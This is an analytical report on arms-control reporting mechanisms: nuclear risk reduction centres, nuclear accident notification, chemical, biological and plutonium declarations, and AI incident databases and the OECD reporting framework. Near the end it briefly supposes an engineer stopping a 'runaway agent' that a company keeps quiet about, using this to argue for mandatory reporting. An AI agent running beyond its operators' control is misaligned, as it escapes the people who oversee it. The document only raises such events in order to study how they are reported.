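The plan had to wait for better relations. In September 1983 the Soviet air force shot down a Korean airliner, and later that month a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported five American missiles. In November Soviet officials misread a NATO exercise as possible preparation for a nuclear strike. These events increased support in Washington for the campaign, and in 1984 the senators sponsored a Senate resolution urging Reagan to negotiate. That July the two governments signed a more modest agreement to add the fax machine to the hotline, as a Defense Department study had recommended. Warner told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that the centres "began to come to fruition only when" the two sides were going to drop their hard rhetoric and negotiate.

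American and Soviet experts met twice in 1986, and negotiators met twice in 1987. On 15 September 1987 George Shultz, the secretary of state who had been wary of Track 2, signed the agreement with his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze. The Americans put their centre in the State Department, and the Soviets put theirs in the Ministry of Defence.

The resulting agreement was narrower than the senators' plan. According to the State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, the centres have no crisis-management role. At first, the agreement required only two kinds of message, both missile-launch notices that the governments had already promised each other in 1971 and 1972. It left out the discussion of doctrines and the senators' list of other events for the centres to handle, including nuclear accidents.

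Some American commentators suspected the Reagan administration of shrinking the plan to keep Congress out of the negotiations. But Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite CIA reports that the American delegation suggested various roles, including notices of military exercises, while the Soviet delegation insisted on nuclear matters only. Both accounts could be true, because the CIA reports describe later meetings. FAS's *The New Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* records that the administration had already reworked the senators' concept before presenting it at Geneva.

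The loss may have been smaller than it looks. Blechman and Krepon had expected most of the centres' work to be technical and to take place before any crisis. A protocol to the agreement also allows either side to send other messages as a gesture of goodwill, so the centres could still carry an urgent explanation that no treaty required. Even in their narrow role, the centres had plenty to do, because the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed that December, required many notices. By the end of 1988, nine months after opening, the American centre had exchanged 1,800 treaty messages with Moscow, almost all of them about that treaty, according to *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012), a State Department fact sheet.

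### Why routine messages matter

Operators at both centres test the line between them every two hours, or about 4,400 times a year. In 2022 the centres exchanged 2,073 notices under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, so there were about two tests for each of these notices.

All this traffic is routine, which helps operators find a broken link within hours instead of during an emergency. The two governments have agreed the wording of each type of notice, so a duty officer can send one without asking a minister, and the officer who receives it knows what it is and which offices need it. Gottemoeller and Zhukov reduce the requirements to three: someone has to pick up the message, pass it to the right agencies, and do so quickly. They want China, Britain and France to set up their own centres.

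On 11 September 2001 the United States put its forces on a higher alert while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was not directed at Russia. No treaty required the message, but staff could send it at once because they sent messages to the same office every day. Its effect is uncertain, since Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone George W. Bush that day and may not have misread the alert anyway.

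A notification can arrive on time and still not reach the people who need it. Before launching a research rocket in January 1995, Norwegian scientists notified the Russian foreign ministry, as the usual procedure required. The notice never reached the defence ministry, for reasons that are still unknown. Russian early-warning crews saw an unexplained rocket, and Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the "nuclear briefcases" that would let them order a strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the Russian centre would have got the notice to the right people. That is plausible because the centre is inside the defence ministry, though somebody there would still have had to warn the radar crews. They concede that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented an inadvertent escalation.

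A working-level line can keep operating when a leaders' line is idle, as happened between Russia and the United States in November 2024. On the 20th the Kremlin said the leaders' crisis hotline was not in use, according to SCMP's *Kremlin says Russia-US hotline to deflate crisis not in use*. The next day, Russia's nuclear risk reduction centre warned Washington 30 minutes before Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In TASS's *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch*, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said Russia had no duty to give a warning because the missile was not intercontinental. Half an hour is enough time to tell radar crews what they are about to see but little else, and it is far short of the 24 hours' notice required for a long-range launch.

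The centres have since lost most of their routine work with each other. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia suspended New START in February 2023, the United States kept sending notices alone until June, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In 2022 New START still accounted for about two-fifths of all messages the American centre exchanged with other countries. Launch notices continue. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other states called for a day's warning of long-range missile and space launches. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the appeal could not be meant for Russia, which already exchanges such notices with the United States, according to Vedomosti's *МИД заявил о несостоятельности призывов США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

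Missile tests are easier to cover with routine notices than cyberattacks because they are scheduled. The United States and Russia began exchanging cyber notices through the centres in 2013, and the American centre also handles them for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a security body of 57 states. The two schemes together produced 26 messages between 2017 and 2022, compared with almost 12,900 under New START. Arrangements for reporting accidents have the same difficulty. If all goes well, they go unused for years, and when an accident does happen, the government that would send the notice has reasons to keep quiet.

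### Accident notices before and after Chernobyl

In June 1982, four years before Chernobyl, an expert group at the International Atomic Energy Agency met to discuss nuclear accidents that cross borders. It concluded that neighbouring countries should agree beforehand on which events to report and how to exchange information. A second group, with experts and observers from 19 member states including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in May 1984 to work out the details. The agency published the result in January 1985 as *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange*. The case is good evidence for the value of having a text ready, though not for the value of Track 2, since the process was official throughout.

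Under the guidelines, a country should tell the authorities in neighbouring countries "forthwith" if an accident could send radioactive material over the border in amounts that matter for safety. Each country should name a contact who is available day and night and should test the channels frequently. Neighbours should agree in advance on what language or code to use, and should have a way to check that a warning is genuine. The guidelines were not binding, and the agency offered them only as a model for agreements between neighbours.

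Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The Soviet Union had taken part in the meeting that drafted the accident-notification guidelines, which had been in print for over a year, but they had no visible effect on what it told neighbouring countries.

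The 1985 guidelines helped diplomats negotiate new agreements after the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986. The IAEA's board decided to pursue the agreements on 21 May, and government experts then negotiated from working drafts. The IAEA's published volume of the negotiating papers includes the guidelines. Member states adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) on 26 September, five months after the accident, and it entered into force a month later.

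The convention closely matches the guidelines. It has the same trigger for notification in nearly the same words, including the phrase "radiological safety significance", and both texts use the word "forthwith". The guidelines list seven kinds of information to send during an emergency. The convention includes all seven and adds the cause of the accident and the expected course of the release. The negotiators had the guidelines among their papers, so they very probably borrowed from them.

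They also strengthened parts of the scheme. They changed "should" to "shall" and extended notification to any state that the accident may affect, however distant, and to the agency, which passes the warning on. Recipients, who were expected to keep information confidential under the guidelines, may now use it freely unless the sender gives it in confidence. In other respects the convention is weaker. The guidelines covered a "potential" release, while the convention applies only if a release has occurred or is "likely". Governments must keep their contact points available continuously but do not have to test the channels.

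The speed of these negotiations supports the more general argument that a crisis turns a ready draft into an agreement. In ordinary times, officials who oppose a scheme can block it at little risk, as the American military and State Department did with the hotline in 1961. A crisis makes inaction riskier, and leaders want something to sign. Their attention may last only months, while drafting from nothing can take years, so an existing text can be finished before they lose interest.

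The hotline fits this argument less well than the convention does, because the Americans had only a recommendation ready in 1962, and the agreement was short enough to write quickly. The centres fit it poorly. A detailed plan for them was available in 1983, the year of the airliner, the false alarm and the NATO exercise, but the two governments took four more years to sign an agreement. One likely reason is that Washington did not share Moscow's alarm. American intelligence agencies did not realise until 1990 how frightened Soviet leaders had been. After Cuba and Chernobyl, by contrast, both superpowers could see what had gone wrong, and a treaty on warnings was an obvious remedy.

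Governments might have produced an accident convention in 1986 even without the guidelines, though more slowly. The closest comparison is the convention on emergency assistance, adopted at the same session, but the agency had published guidelines for that one too. So there is no similar treaty from those months that was drafted without guidelines.

Working quickly from an existing draft also left some hard questions unresolved. The guidelines dealt with nuclear facilities, and the convention likewise does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons. States "may" report those, and the five nuclear powers declared that they would do so voluntarily. Before the signing, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that a number of governments feared loopholes in the wording could be used to justify delay and secrecy. The convention requires notification "forthwith" but sets no deadline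 in hours, and the state that had the accident is the first to judge whether it matters to other countries.

In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals. Russia denied having had an accident, and no government sent a notice. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm anyone, so the failure to notify may not have breached the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

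## Declarations of chemicals, biological facilities and plutonium

Governments send accident notices when something has gone wrong, but declarations are due every year, mostly from factories and laboratories that have done nothing wrong. Their owners would often prefer to keep the contents private. Chemical plants now make declarations under a treaty that has its own inspectors. Governments describe their biological laboratories on voluntary forms that nobody checks, and nine states agreed in the late 1990s to publish their holdings of civil plutonium. Outsiders worked on all three kinds of declaration, but they achieved the least on biology, even though they started there first.

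### What a chemical plant has to declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in January 1993, took effect in April 1997 and had 193 member states by 2025, according to *The Pugwash CBW Working Group & the CWC* (Rozei, 2025). Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses, so a ban on possessing them would have shut down much of the chemical industry. The convention instead sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them.

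Schedule 1 contains chemicals, such as sarin, that have little or no use except as weapons. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial use, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics. The quantities below apply to a plant's activity in one year. The Schedule 2 quantities come from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, and the Schedule 3 inspection threshold comes from the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016).

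| Chemicals | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with a star | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, the rest | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 (production only) | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

For every Schedule 2 chemical, the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold. Plants between the two must submit declarations but are not routinely inspected.

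Suppose a factory turns thiodiglycol into another commercial chemical. Thiodiglycol is in part B of Schedule 2 because it can also be turned into mustard gas in one step. The factory consumed 0.8 tonnes in 2023, 1.4 tonnes in 2024 and 0.7 tonnes in 2025, and expects to consume 0.6 tonnes in 2026. The rule covers any plant that exceeded the threshold in one of the previous three years, so it covers this factory because of its 2024 consumption. The factory's government must tell the OPCW by the end of March 2026 where the factory is, what it does, how much thiodiglycol it used in 2025 and for what purpose.

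The factory will not face routine inspections, because 1.4 tonnes is well below the ten-tonne threshold. If its use stays under a tonne, the duty to declare lapses at the start of 2028, when 2024 drops out of the three-year window. But if a large order pushes consumption to 12 tonnes, inspectors can arrive with 48 hours' notice and stay for up to 96 hours. They may compare the factory's records with its declaration and take samples to look for undeclared chemicals.

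Routine inspections cover only sites that a government has declared. A member state can demand a challenge inspection of any other site, with 12 hours' notice. According to the UK government, no state has ever done so. The schedules can also lag behind the development of new chemicals. Until June 2020, Schedule 1 did not cover the Novichok nerve agents, one of which poisoned a former Russian spy in England in 2018.

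### Pugwash in the chemical factories

The biological weapons treaty of 1972 obliged its members to negotiate a chemical weapons treaty, but serious multilateral talks began only in 1984. By then a Pugwash study group on chemical weapons had been meeting for ten years. *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime* (Robinson, 1998) is the fullest account of the group's work. Julian Perry Robinson, a British chemist, took part in most of what he describes, so he knows it well but is hardly neutral. He warns that his conclusions about Pugwash's influence are tentative, and they are hard for anyone else to test because Pugwash does not allow participants to reveal who said what without permission.

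Between 1974 and 1992 the group held 25 meetings with 312 people from 38 countries. Its most practical work was on visits to ordinary chemical factories, where inspectors would have to verify under a treaty that nobody was making weapons. The group used contacts at companies including Shell and Bayer to arrange trial inspections in West Germany in 1977, the United States in 1978, Sweden in 1979 and Switzerland in 1982. A visit to East Germany, postponed in 1980, took place in 1987. Robinson considers the planning before the visits especially important because senior people in the industry learned from it what a treaty would require of them.

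Some of the ideas the group discussed had come from governments. In one case, officials used the unofficial forum to test a scheme for tracking phosphorus, which nerve gases contain. A company that buys much more phosphorus than it sells in its products would have to explain the difference. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had paid the Midwest Research Institute in Kansas City to develop this idea into a system of accounts. The agency then wanted to know how West European companies would react, and the Pugwash group gave the people working on the scheme a place to continue.

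Methods for analysing samples went from the Pugwash group to the official talks. An inspector's sample may contain only traces of a nerve agent or its breakdown products, mixed with a lot of dirt. Members of the Finnish Pugwash group started a research project on the problem, with support from Finland's foreign ministry. Together with a Dutch defence laboratory and the Pugwash group, they had several laboratories analyse similar samples and compare results. The project's reports became known as the "blue books". In 1988 a Finnish delegate presented the thirteenth to the Conference on Disarmament (1988), the Geneva body negotiating the treaty. This is probably the best-documented transfer from Pugwash to the chemical talks, since there are written records of the series, its sponsor and its arrival in Geneva.

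Robinson says that a study of thiodiglycol, which Iraq had bought on the world market to make mustard gas, had "concrete influence" on the control schedules. For the study, the Pugwash group and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace institute, held two meetings in 1990 to work out who normally produced the chemical and what they used it for. Knowing this, they could ask which kind of declaration or inspection would reveal a diversion. Robinson's claim is plausible because the people writing the schedules were by then coming to the meetings. Attendance had grown from ten at a workshop in 1976 to 66 at one in January 1988, and by 1992 members of national negotiating teams outnumbered the traditional participants.

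Robinson also directed the Harvard Sussex Program with the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. The programme formally began in 1990, two years after the two men started a quarterly bulletin on the treaty (Meselson Archive, *Harvard-Sussex Program*). Cooper's *Inspections on Request* (1990), which he published in the bulletin while technical adviser to the British delegation, discussed how far challenge inspections should reach. The programme seems to have mattered mainly as a source of information that every delegation could use. Once the treaty existed, its Provisional Technical Secretariat (1993) endorsed a joint information project with the two universities.

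### Governments run their own trials

Officials had their own reason to try out inspections, which was to learn how much staff and money an inspectorate would need. Canada's *Systems study international verification organisation* (1987) found this very hard to estimate without trial inspections at existing plants. By March 1989 the United States, the Soviet Union, Sweden, Hungary, Italy and Brazil had all held trial inspections, as Lewis (1989) reported in *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban*. The American trial lasted three days at a plant in West Virginia that made chemicals with possible uses in weapons. The plant's owner, Akzo, had volunteered it under an agreement between the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the chemical manufacturers' association. Later papers of the Conference on Disarmament include trial reports from Yugoslavia, West Germany, New Zealand and Spain.

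Robinson presents these trials as an imitation of the Pugwash visits. The visits preceded the trials by more than a decade, and some technical experts in the Geneva delegations belonged to the study group. But a trial run is an obvious step before sending outside inspectors into factories, and the Canadian study suggests that governments would have thought of it anyway. There is a stronger case for Pugwash's contribution in June 1991, when it held a workshop to compare the governments' results, because nobody else had arranged to compare them.

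Chemical companies worried that an inspector might leave with a recipe or a customer list. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) describes how the main Western industry associations backed the treaty in principle, met the negotiators regularly in Geneva and insisted on protection for business secrets. They particularly wanted a separate agreement for each plant that set out in advance how inspections there would work. Sweden proposed dropping these agreements because of their cost, but the final treaty requires one for an inspected Schedule 2 site unless the OPCW and the host government agree that it is unnecessary.

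Iraq had made its mustard gas partly from chemicals bought on the open market, so companies stood to gain from inspections that could show they were not suppliers. Companies were also used to regulators, since many industrialised countries already monitored chemical plants for health and environmental reasons.

Governments also had secrets to protect at military bases. Britain tested a form of managed access, in which the host may restrict what inspectors see but must satisfy them by other means. At four military sites, inspectors got access to a random selection of places instead of the whole site. The British concluded that inspectors could do their job even where a state keeps nuclear weapons. France proposed in 1989 that the treaty include an annex on confidential information. Two of the protections that made inspection acceptable therefore came from governments, while industry contributed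 much to the plant agreements.

Trials were useful only because governments had become willing to admit inspectors. The United States proposed challenge inspections in its 1984 draft treaty. At that time, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the Americans and Soviets had not yet conducted even a routine inspection of each other. Moscow accepted the plan in principle in 1987. UNIDIR's *On-Site Inspections* (2023) attributes the wider change in attitude to Gorbachev's policy of openness and to that year's missile treaty, whose inspections worked. International pressure also grew after chemical weapons were used in the Iran–Iraq war. According to GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), President George H. W. Bush removed another obstacle in May 1991 by promising to give up chemical retaliation and destroy all American stocks once the treaty was in force.

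By then some American officials had become less keen on challenge inspections and wanted a limited right to refuse them. The treaty gives no such right, although the host may manage inspectors' access. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote to stop it, whereas an inspection under the nuclear test-ban treaty needs a majority vote to go ahead.

The Pugwash workshops cannot explain these political decisions. Robinson himself thinks industry might have joined the talks without Pugwash, though more slowly and with more friction. That seems fair for the early years, but by 1989 the American government was arranging inspections directly with the manufacturers' association, and the unofficial channel to industry mattered less.

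### Biological laboratories

Pugwash biologists were planning trial inspections of laboratories more than ten years before the group first visited a chemical plant. The idea came from a conference in Dubrovnik in September 1963, where, according to Robinson, several of them discussed it on the beach. Meselson had just visited the arms control agency of the Western European Union, a defence alliance. The agency's inspectors periodically visited laboratories in member countries and looked at production records and the direction of research. The biologists proposed trying such inspections in a few countries from the West, the Soviet bloc and neutral Europe.

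By October 1965 the proposal had attracted interest in Czechoslovakia, Sweden, Denmark and Austria. An official from the alliance's agency advised a planning meeting in Stockholm on the questionnaires laboratories should complete before a visit. SIPRI, which the Swedish parliament was about to found, took over the project and sponsored trial inspections in different parts of Europe. It told British ministers about the results before Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons.

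The 1972 treaty nevertheless provides for no inspections. By early 1971 the negotiating governments were deciding against any serious verification, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union objected. Outsiders probably had more effect on the ban itself than on its verification. Meselson introduced Henry Kissinger to the subject at a Pugwash meeting in 1967, and Robinson considers Kissinger the main influence on President Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly enlarged its weapons programme, as Russia admitted in 1992.

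Members first tried to repair the omission with voluntary declarations. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information every year on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and in 1991 they added defence research, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. Until the early 2020s, fewer than half of the members sent in their forms in a typical year. States are legally required to submit chemical declarations to the OPCW, which can check them on site, but no organisation has the power to check the biological ones. A missing form is also hard to interpret, because the government may be hiding a laboratory, or it may have none to report and no official with time to fill in the form.

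Biological declarations cannot rely on quantities as the chemical schedules do. A few microbes can grow into a large culture within days, which a declared tonne of thiodiglycol cannot do, so a threshold in kilograms would miss most of the danger. The forms therefore describe buildings and activities, which usually have innocent explanations, although the same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon.

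In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a binding protocol, again with plenty of outside help. According to a history by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Scientists Working Group on Biological and Chemical Weapons wrote many technical reports for the negotiators. Pugwash ran workshops with the diplomats in Geneva, as it had for the chemical treaty. The 2001 draft combined compulsory declarations with visits to randomly chosen facilities and investigations of suspected violations.

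The United States rejected the protocol on 25 July 2001. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that it would not catch a determined cheat and would put confidential business information and national security at risk. American drug companies had opposed routine visits. A drug firm's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe or the conditions in which it grows, and a defence laboratory does not want to reveal which diseases its country cannot yet treat.

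Supporters could reply that managed access had protected similar secrets in chemical plants. They also said that visits were meant to make cheating riskier, not to prove innocence. The first reply answers the companies' worry reasonably well. The second is less persuasive, because a government may see little point in risking its secrets even slightly for a visit that is unlikely to find anything. An inspector who cannot see a process at a chemical plant can still compare the quantities going in and coming out, but there may be nothing comparable to measure in a biological laboratory.

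American opposition was decisive because the talks worked by consensus, although several other governments also disliked parts of the draft. As a result, the biological treaty has no formal compliance checks, while the chemical treaty has some 200 pages of verification procedures (Thränert 2018, in *Freeing the World*). Members of the biological treaty are still discussing how to strengthen it. According to Pugwash's *Chemical and biological weapons*, their latest working group met for the ninth time this August, 25 years after the American rejection.

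### Estimates of the world's plutonium

Plutonium can be weighed, and physicists can calculate how fast reactors make it. Greco notes that the IAEA's system of accounts covers only uranium, plutonium and thorium, whose radioactivity also makes them easier to detect. But the agency keeps its inspection findings confidential, and the nuclear-armed states do not have to open all their civil plants to it. At the start of the 1990s, no official public figure existed for the world's plutonium.

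*World Inventory of Plutonium and Highly Enriched Uranium 1992*, a 1993 SIPRI book by David Albright, Frans Berkhout and William Walker, estimated the world's stocks of both materials. The basic calculation for civil plutonium is fairly simple. About one per cent of the used fuel from an ordinary power reactor is plutonium, so a factory that processes 800 tonnes of used fuel a year separates about 8 tonnes of plutonium. The stock of separated civil plutonium is the total output of all such factories minus what reactors have burned as new fuel. Electricity companies and fuel processors published enough about their operations for outsiders to do this calculation. Estimates for military plutonium were less certain, because governments hid the history of their production reactors.

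Nine states later agreed on guidelines for managing civil plutonium, which the IAEA published in March 1998. The states were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Japan, Germany, Belgium and Switzerland. Each promised to publish its holdings annually. They round the figure for separated plutonium, the kind easiest to use in a weapon, to the nearest 100 kg. The guidelines are voluntary and add no inspections.

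The 1993 book came early enough that it could have prompted these declarations, but other pressures are enough to explain the guidelines. Russia and the United States were dismantling warheads and had to decide what to do with the plutonium. European and Japanese stocks of separated civil plutonium were growing faster than reactors could use them. Japan had shipped more than a tonne home from France in the winter of 1992–93, which drew protests along the route, and it had good reason to reassure its neighbours. The governments also knew roughly how much plutonium they owned without the book. Its estimates may have made a modest contribution by making secrecy less valuable, since a government gains little by hiding a number that anyone can look up to within a few per cent.

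Independent estimates clearly made the plutonium declarations checkable. Anyone can compare a country's published stock with the output of its factories and the fuel its reactors have received, and ask about any gap. In 2014 Japan had to explain why its recent figures omitted about 640 kg of plutonium, which was in fresh fuel that operators had loaded into a reactor but never used.

Outside checks of published plutonium figures can find a clerical error of hundreds of kilograms, but not a discrepancy as small as the amount needed for one bomb. The IAEA assumes that a state could make a first nuclear weapon from about 8 kg of plutonium. Rounding to the nearest 100 kg can hide up to 50 kg, about six times that amount. If a country holds 100 tonnes, an outside estimate accurate to 5 per cent leaves an uncertainty of 5 tonnes. Because publication is voluntary, a country can also stop without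 breaking the law, as China did after publishing its figure for the end of 2016.

### What made declarations tolerable

| | Chemicals | Biological facilities | Civil plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states declare | Plants and quantities | Laboratories and activities | Quantities |
| Protection during inspections | Managed access and plant agreements | Managed access, in a draft that failed | Not needed, as the guidelines add no inspections |
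| Industry | Agreed, on conditions | American drug companies opposed routine visits | Largely state-owned or closely regulated |
| Independent estimate | Partial, from trade and production data | None of much use | Good for civil stocks |
| Result | Binding and inspected | Voluntary and unchecked | Voluntary and public |

Countable material seems to have mattered most, because the other protections work better when there is something to count. An inspector who may not look at a process can still check a quantity against the declaration, and a company can agree to that without revealing its method. Independent estimates also start from quantities. In biology, there is little evidence to begin with, and every restriction on what an inspector sees removes some of it.

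The chemical declarations became binding while the plutonium ones stayed voluntary because governments had different aims, not because one material was easier to count. Chemical negotiators wanted to eliminate a whole class of weapon, and governments had just seen Iraq use such weapons. The nine plutonium states intended to keep using their material and only wanted to show that they were looking after it.

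Advanced AI chips are like plutonium in that few facilities make them and outsiders can estimate how much exists, in the case of chips from sales. But they are also like fermenters, because counting them doesn't show how they are used, and checking their use could expose the kinds of secrets that the US government wanted to keep from biological inspectors.

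## AI incident databases and the reporting laws that followed

The people who first collected AI incidents had no right to see companies' records, so they worked from news stories. Within about five years, the European Union and California had required companies to report some of the same kinds of events. The evidence supports only a limited link between the databases and these laws. People from the AI Incident Database helped draft the OECD's work on incidents, but the laws' triggers and deadlines mostly came from elsewhere.

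### How a case becomes a record

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database, thanks five people for collecting many of the database's early cases. Two of them, Roman Yampolskiy and Catherine Olsson, supplied an initial set of links. According to the database's history page, Sam Yoon, a research assistant, searched Google for key words from those links and read the promising results on the first three pages. The paper also thanks Charlie Pownall, who kept his own list of AI controversies, now the AIAAIC Repository. The two collections have therefore shared cases from the start, and a case that appears in both may have been found by only one person.

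Today anyone can submit a case, and editors decide whether to admit it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event and to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Somebody must also have suffered harm or come close to it, which the guide defines fairly strictly. It is a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, because the safeguard worked. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on is usually an "issue", the database's word for a danger that has not yet led to an event.

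Editors of the AI Incident Database record allegations without ruling on whether they are true, which is why so many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". They put all the news stories about one event, and any later lawsuit, into one record. This is easy for a car crash, but *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a harder case. An algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud, some of the children went into foster care, and nobody can say exactly when the incident began or ended. Editors could file it as one record or as one for each family. A chatbot with millions of users raises the same problem, since it can make the same mistake thousands of times.

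Volunteers and researchers then classify the records. One scheme, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes the harm, and another describes what the system was for, how it worked and why it failed. As of 2024, out of more than 750 incidents, researchers had applied the CSET scheme to 214 and the other to 188. Automated sorting is faster but harder to check. MIT publishes the results of a language-model pipeline that puts 26 per cent of reported incidents in the "high-risk" category of the EU's AI Act and another 5 per cent among its prohibited uses. If that is roughly right, more than two thirds of reported incidents involve systems outside both categories.

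AIAAIC has a wider scope than the AI Incident Database. It also covers job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). But it has recorded less about each case. According to *Why We Need to Know More* (2022), AIAAIC recorded a year, a country and the system's operator, while the AI Incident Database had fields for beginning and end dates, the developer and the system's level of autonomy.

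By September 2024 AIAAIC held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues. The newest record on the AI Incident Database's home page in mid-November 2026 was number 1,828, which slightly overstates the total because editors retire duplicates. In January 2026 the database held more than 5,000 news stories and other reports about its incidents, according to its *Funding the AIID*.

### What the press does not cover

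None of these numbers measures how often AI causes harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters that an event has to pass to enter a database: somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved, and publish a report that the database picks up, and the report has to fit the database's definition. If a shocking answer from an American chatbot had a 90 per cent chance of passing each filter, and a biased decision in a welfare office had a 50 per cent chance, about 66 per cent of the chatbot cases would reach the database (0.9⁴), but only 6 per cent of the welfare cases (0.5⁴). The database would contain about ten times as many chatbot cases even if the two were equally common.

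*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that submitters send in only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report, almost all from English-language media. The number of stories attached to an incident is also a poor guide to public interest, because one keen submitter often supplies most of them. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) examined data in which Tesla and Facebook each accounted for about 6 per cent of the AI Incident Database. The two companies may have had more failures than others, or more reporters covering them.

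A determined editor can correct some of this, but doing so introduces a new distortion. The database added 148 records between May and July 2026. Daniel Atherton, who compiles its quarterly summaries, had noticed stories about faked videos in Kosovo's election and worked backwards through the local press. Of the 25 new records that he groups under political influence, 14 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) warns readers of *AI Incident Roundup* not to take this cluster as a measure of frequency. The incidents belong in the database, and most would otherwise have gone unnoticed outside Kosovo, but a government that set its priorities by counting records would focus too heavily on Kosovo's elections.

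The largest gap in AI incident databases is near misses inside AI companies. If an engineer stops a runaway agent and the company keeps quiet, the databases have no story to collect. Better editing cannot fill this gap, which is the strongest reason to make reporting mandatory.

### What the OECD took

The OECD was consulting on a "Global AI Incident Tracker" by March 2022 and held informal workshops on a draft definition that July and August, according to an OECD stocktaking paper. In January 2023 it set up an expert group on AI incidents. Officials from the European Commission, the White House and the US standards agency NIST co-chaired the group with a Slovenian researcher. Its members came from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups.

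Several of them came from the AI Incident Database. Its founder, Sean McGregor, took part, as did Heather Frase, then at CSET, who later co-wrote the lessons for editors. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, thank Kevin Paeth, another co-author of those lessons, for "initial research, stocktaking and drafting". Paeth had edited the unofficial database, so his help in writing the intergovernmental text is an unusually clear documented case of transfer from one to the other.

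Perset and Aranda explain that the OECD's list of harms is so close to the EU's because the OECD based its definition partly on the one then proposed for the AI Act. The OECD also drew on its own 2022 concept note and on the experts' discussions, which a European Commission official chaired.

The OECD departed from the AI Incident Database on near misses. It calls an event an incident only if harm results, and a "hazard" if the event could plausibly have led to harm or still could. The database counts a near harm as an incident, so a self-driving car that runs a red light and hits nobody is an incident in the database and a hazard under the OECD's definitions. The OECD also influenced the database in turn. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues announced that the database would bring its "issues" into line with the OECD's "hazards". The editors' guide of October 2026 still uses "issue", and to match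 the OECD the database would have to move near harms into that category as well as rename it.

The borrowing is easiest to trace in the reporting form. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, began with 88 possible fields from four sources: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls and its own incident monitor. They kept the ten fields that appeared in at least three of the four and added nineteen that they thought useful. Only seven of the 29 are compulsory:

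| Compulsory field | What the reporter supplies |
|---|---|
| Title | A name for the event |
| Description | What happened |
| Link to the AI system | For example direct cause, contributing factor or misuse |
| Submitter | Role, affiliation and relation to the event |
| Supporting material | Documents or links |
| Severity | From hazard to disaster |
| Type of harm | For example physical, economic or to rights |

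The date, the country and the names of the product and the company are optional. That makes it easier for a member of the public to file a report, but a regulator would need most of those details before it could act. The framework lets national authorities make more fields compulsory.

The AI Incident Database was one of four acknowledged sources for the OECD's form. The other three belonged to the OECD, so a field could reach the threshold of three without appearing in the database, and the OECD would probably have produced a fairly similar form without it. The volunteers' more distinctive contribution was probably their experience of cases that do not fit a form, and the OECD says it can learn from how they vet submissions.

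AIAAIC is not among the four sources, and Pownall is not in the acknowledgements of either OECD paper. When the OECD launched its monitor, it said the tool would one day pool information about "AI incidents and controversies". AIAAIC's name also includes "incidents" and "controversies", but these are ordinary words, and the overlap is evidence only that the two projects had similar interests.

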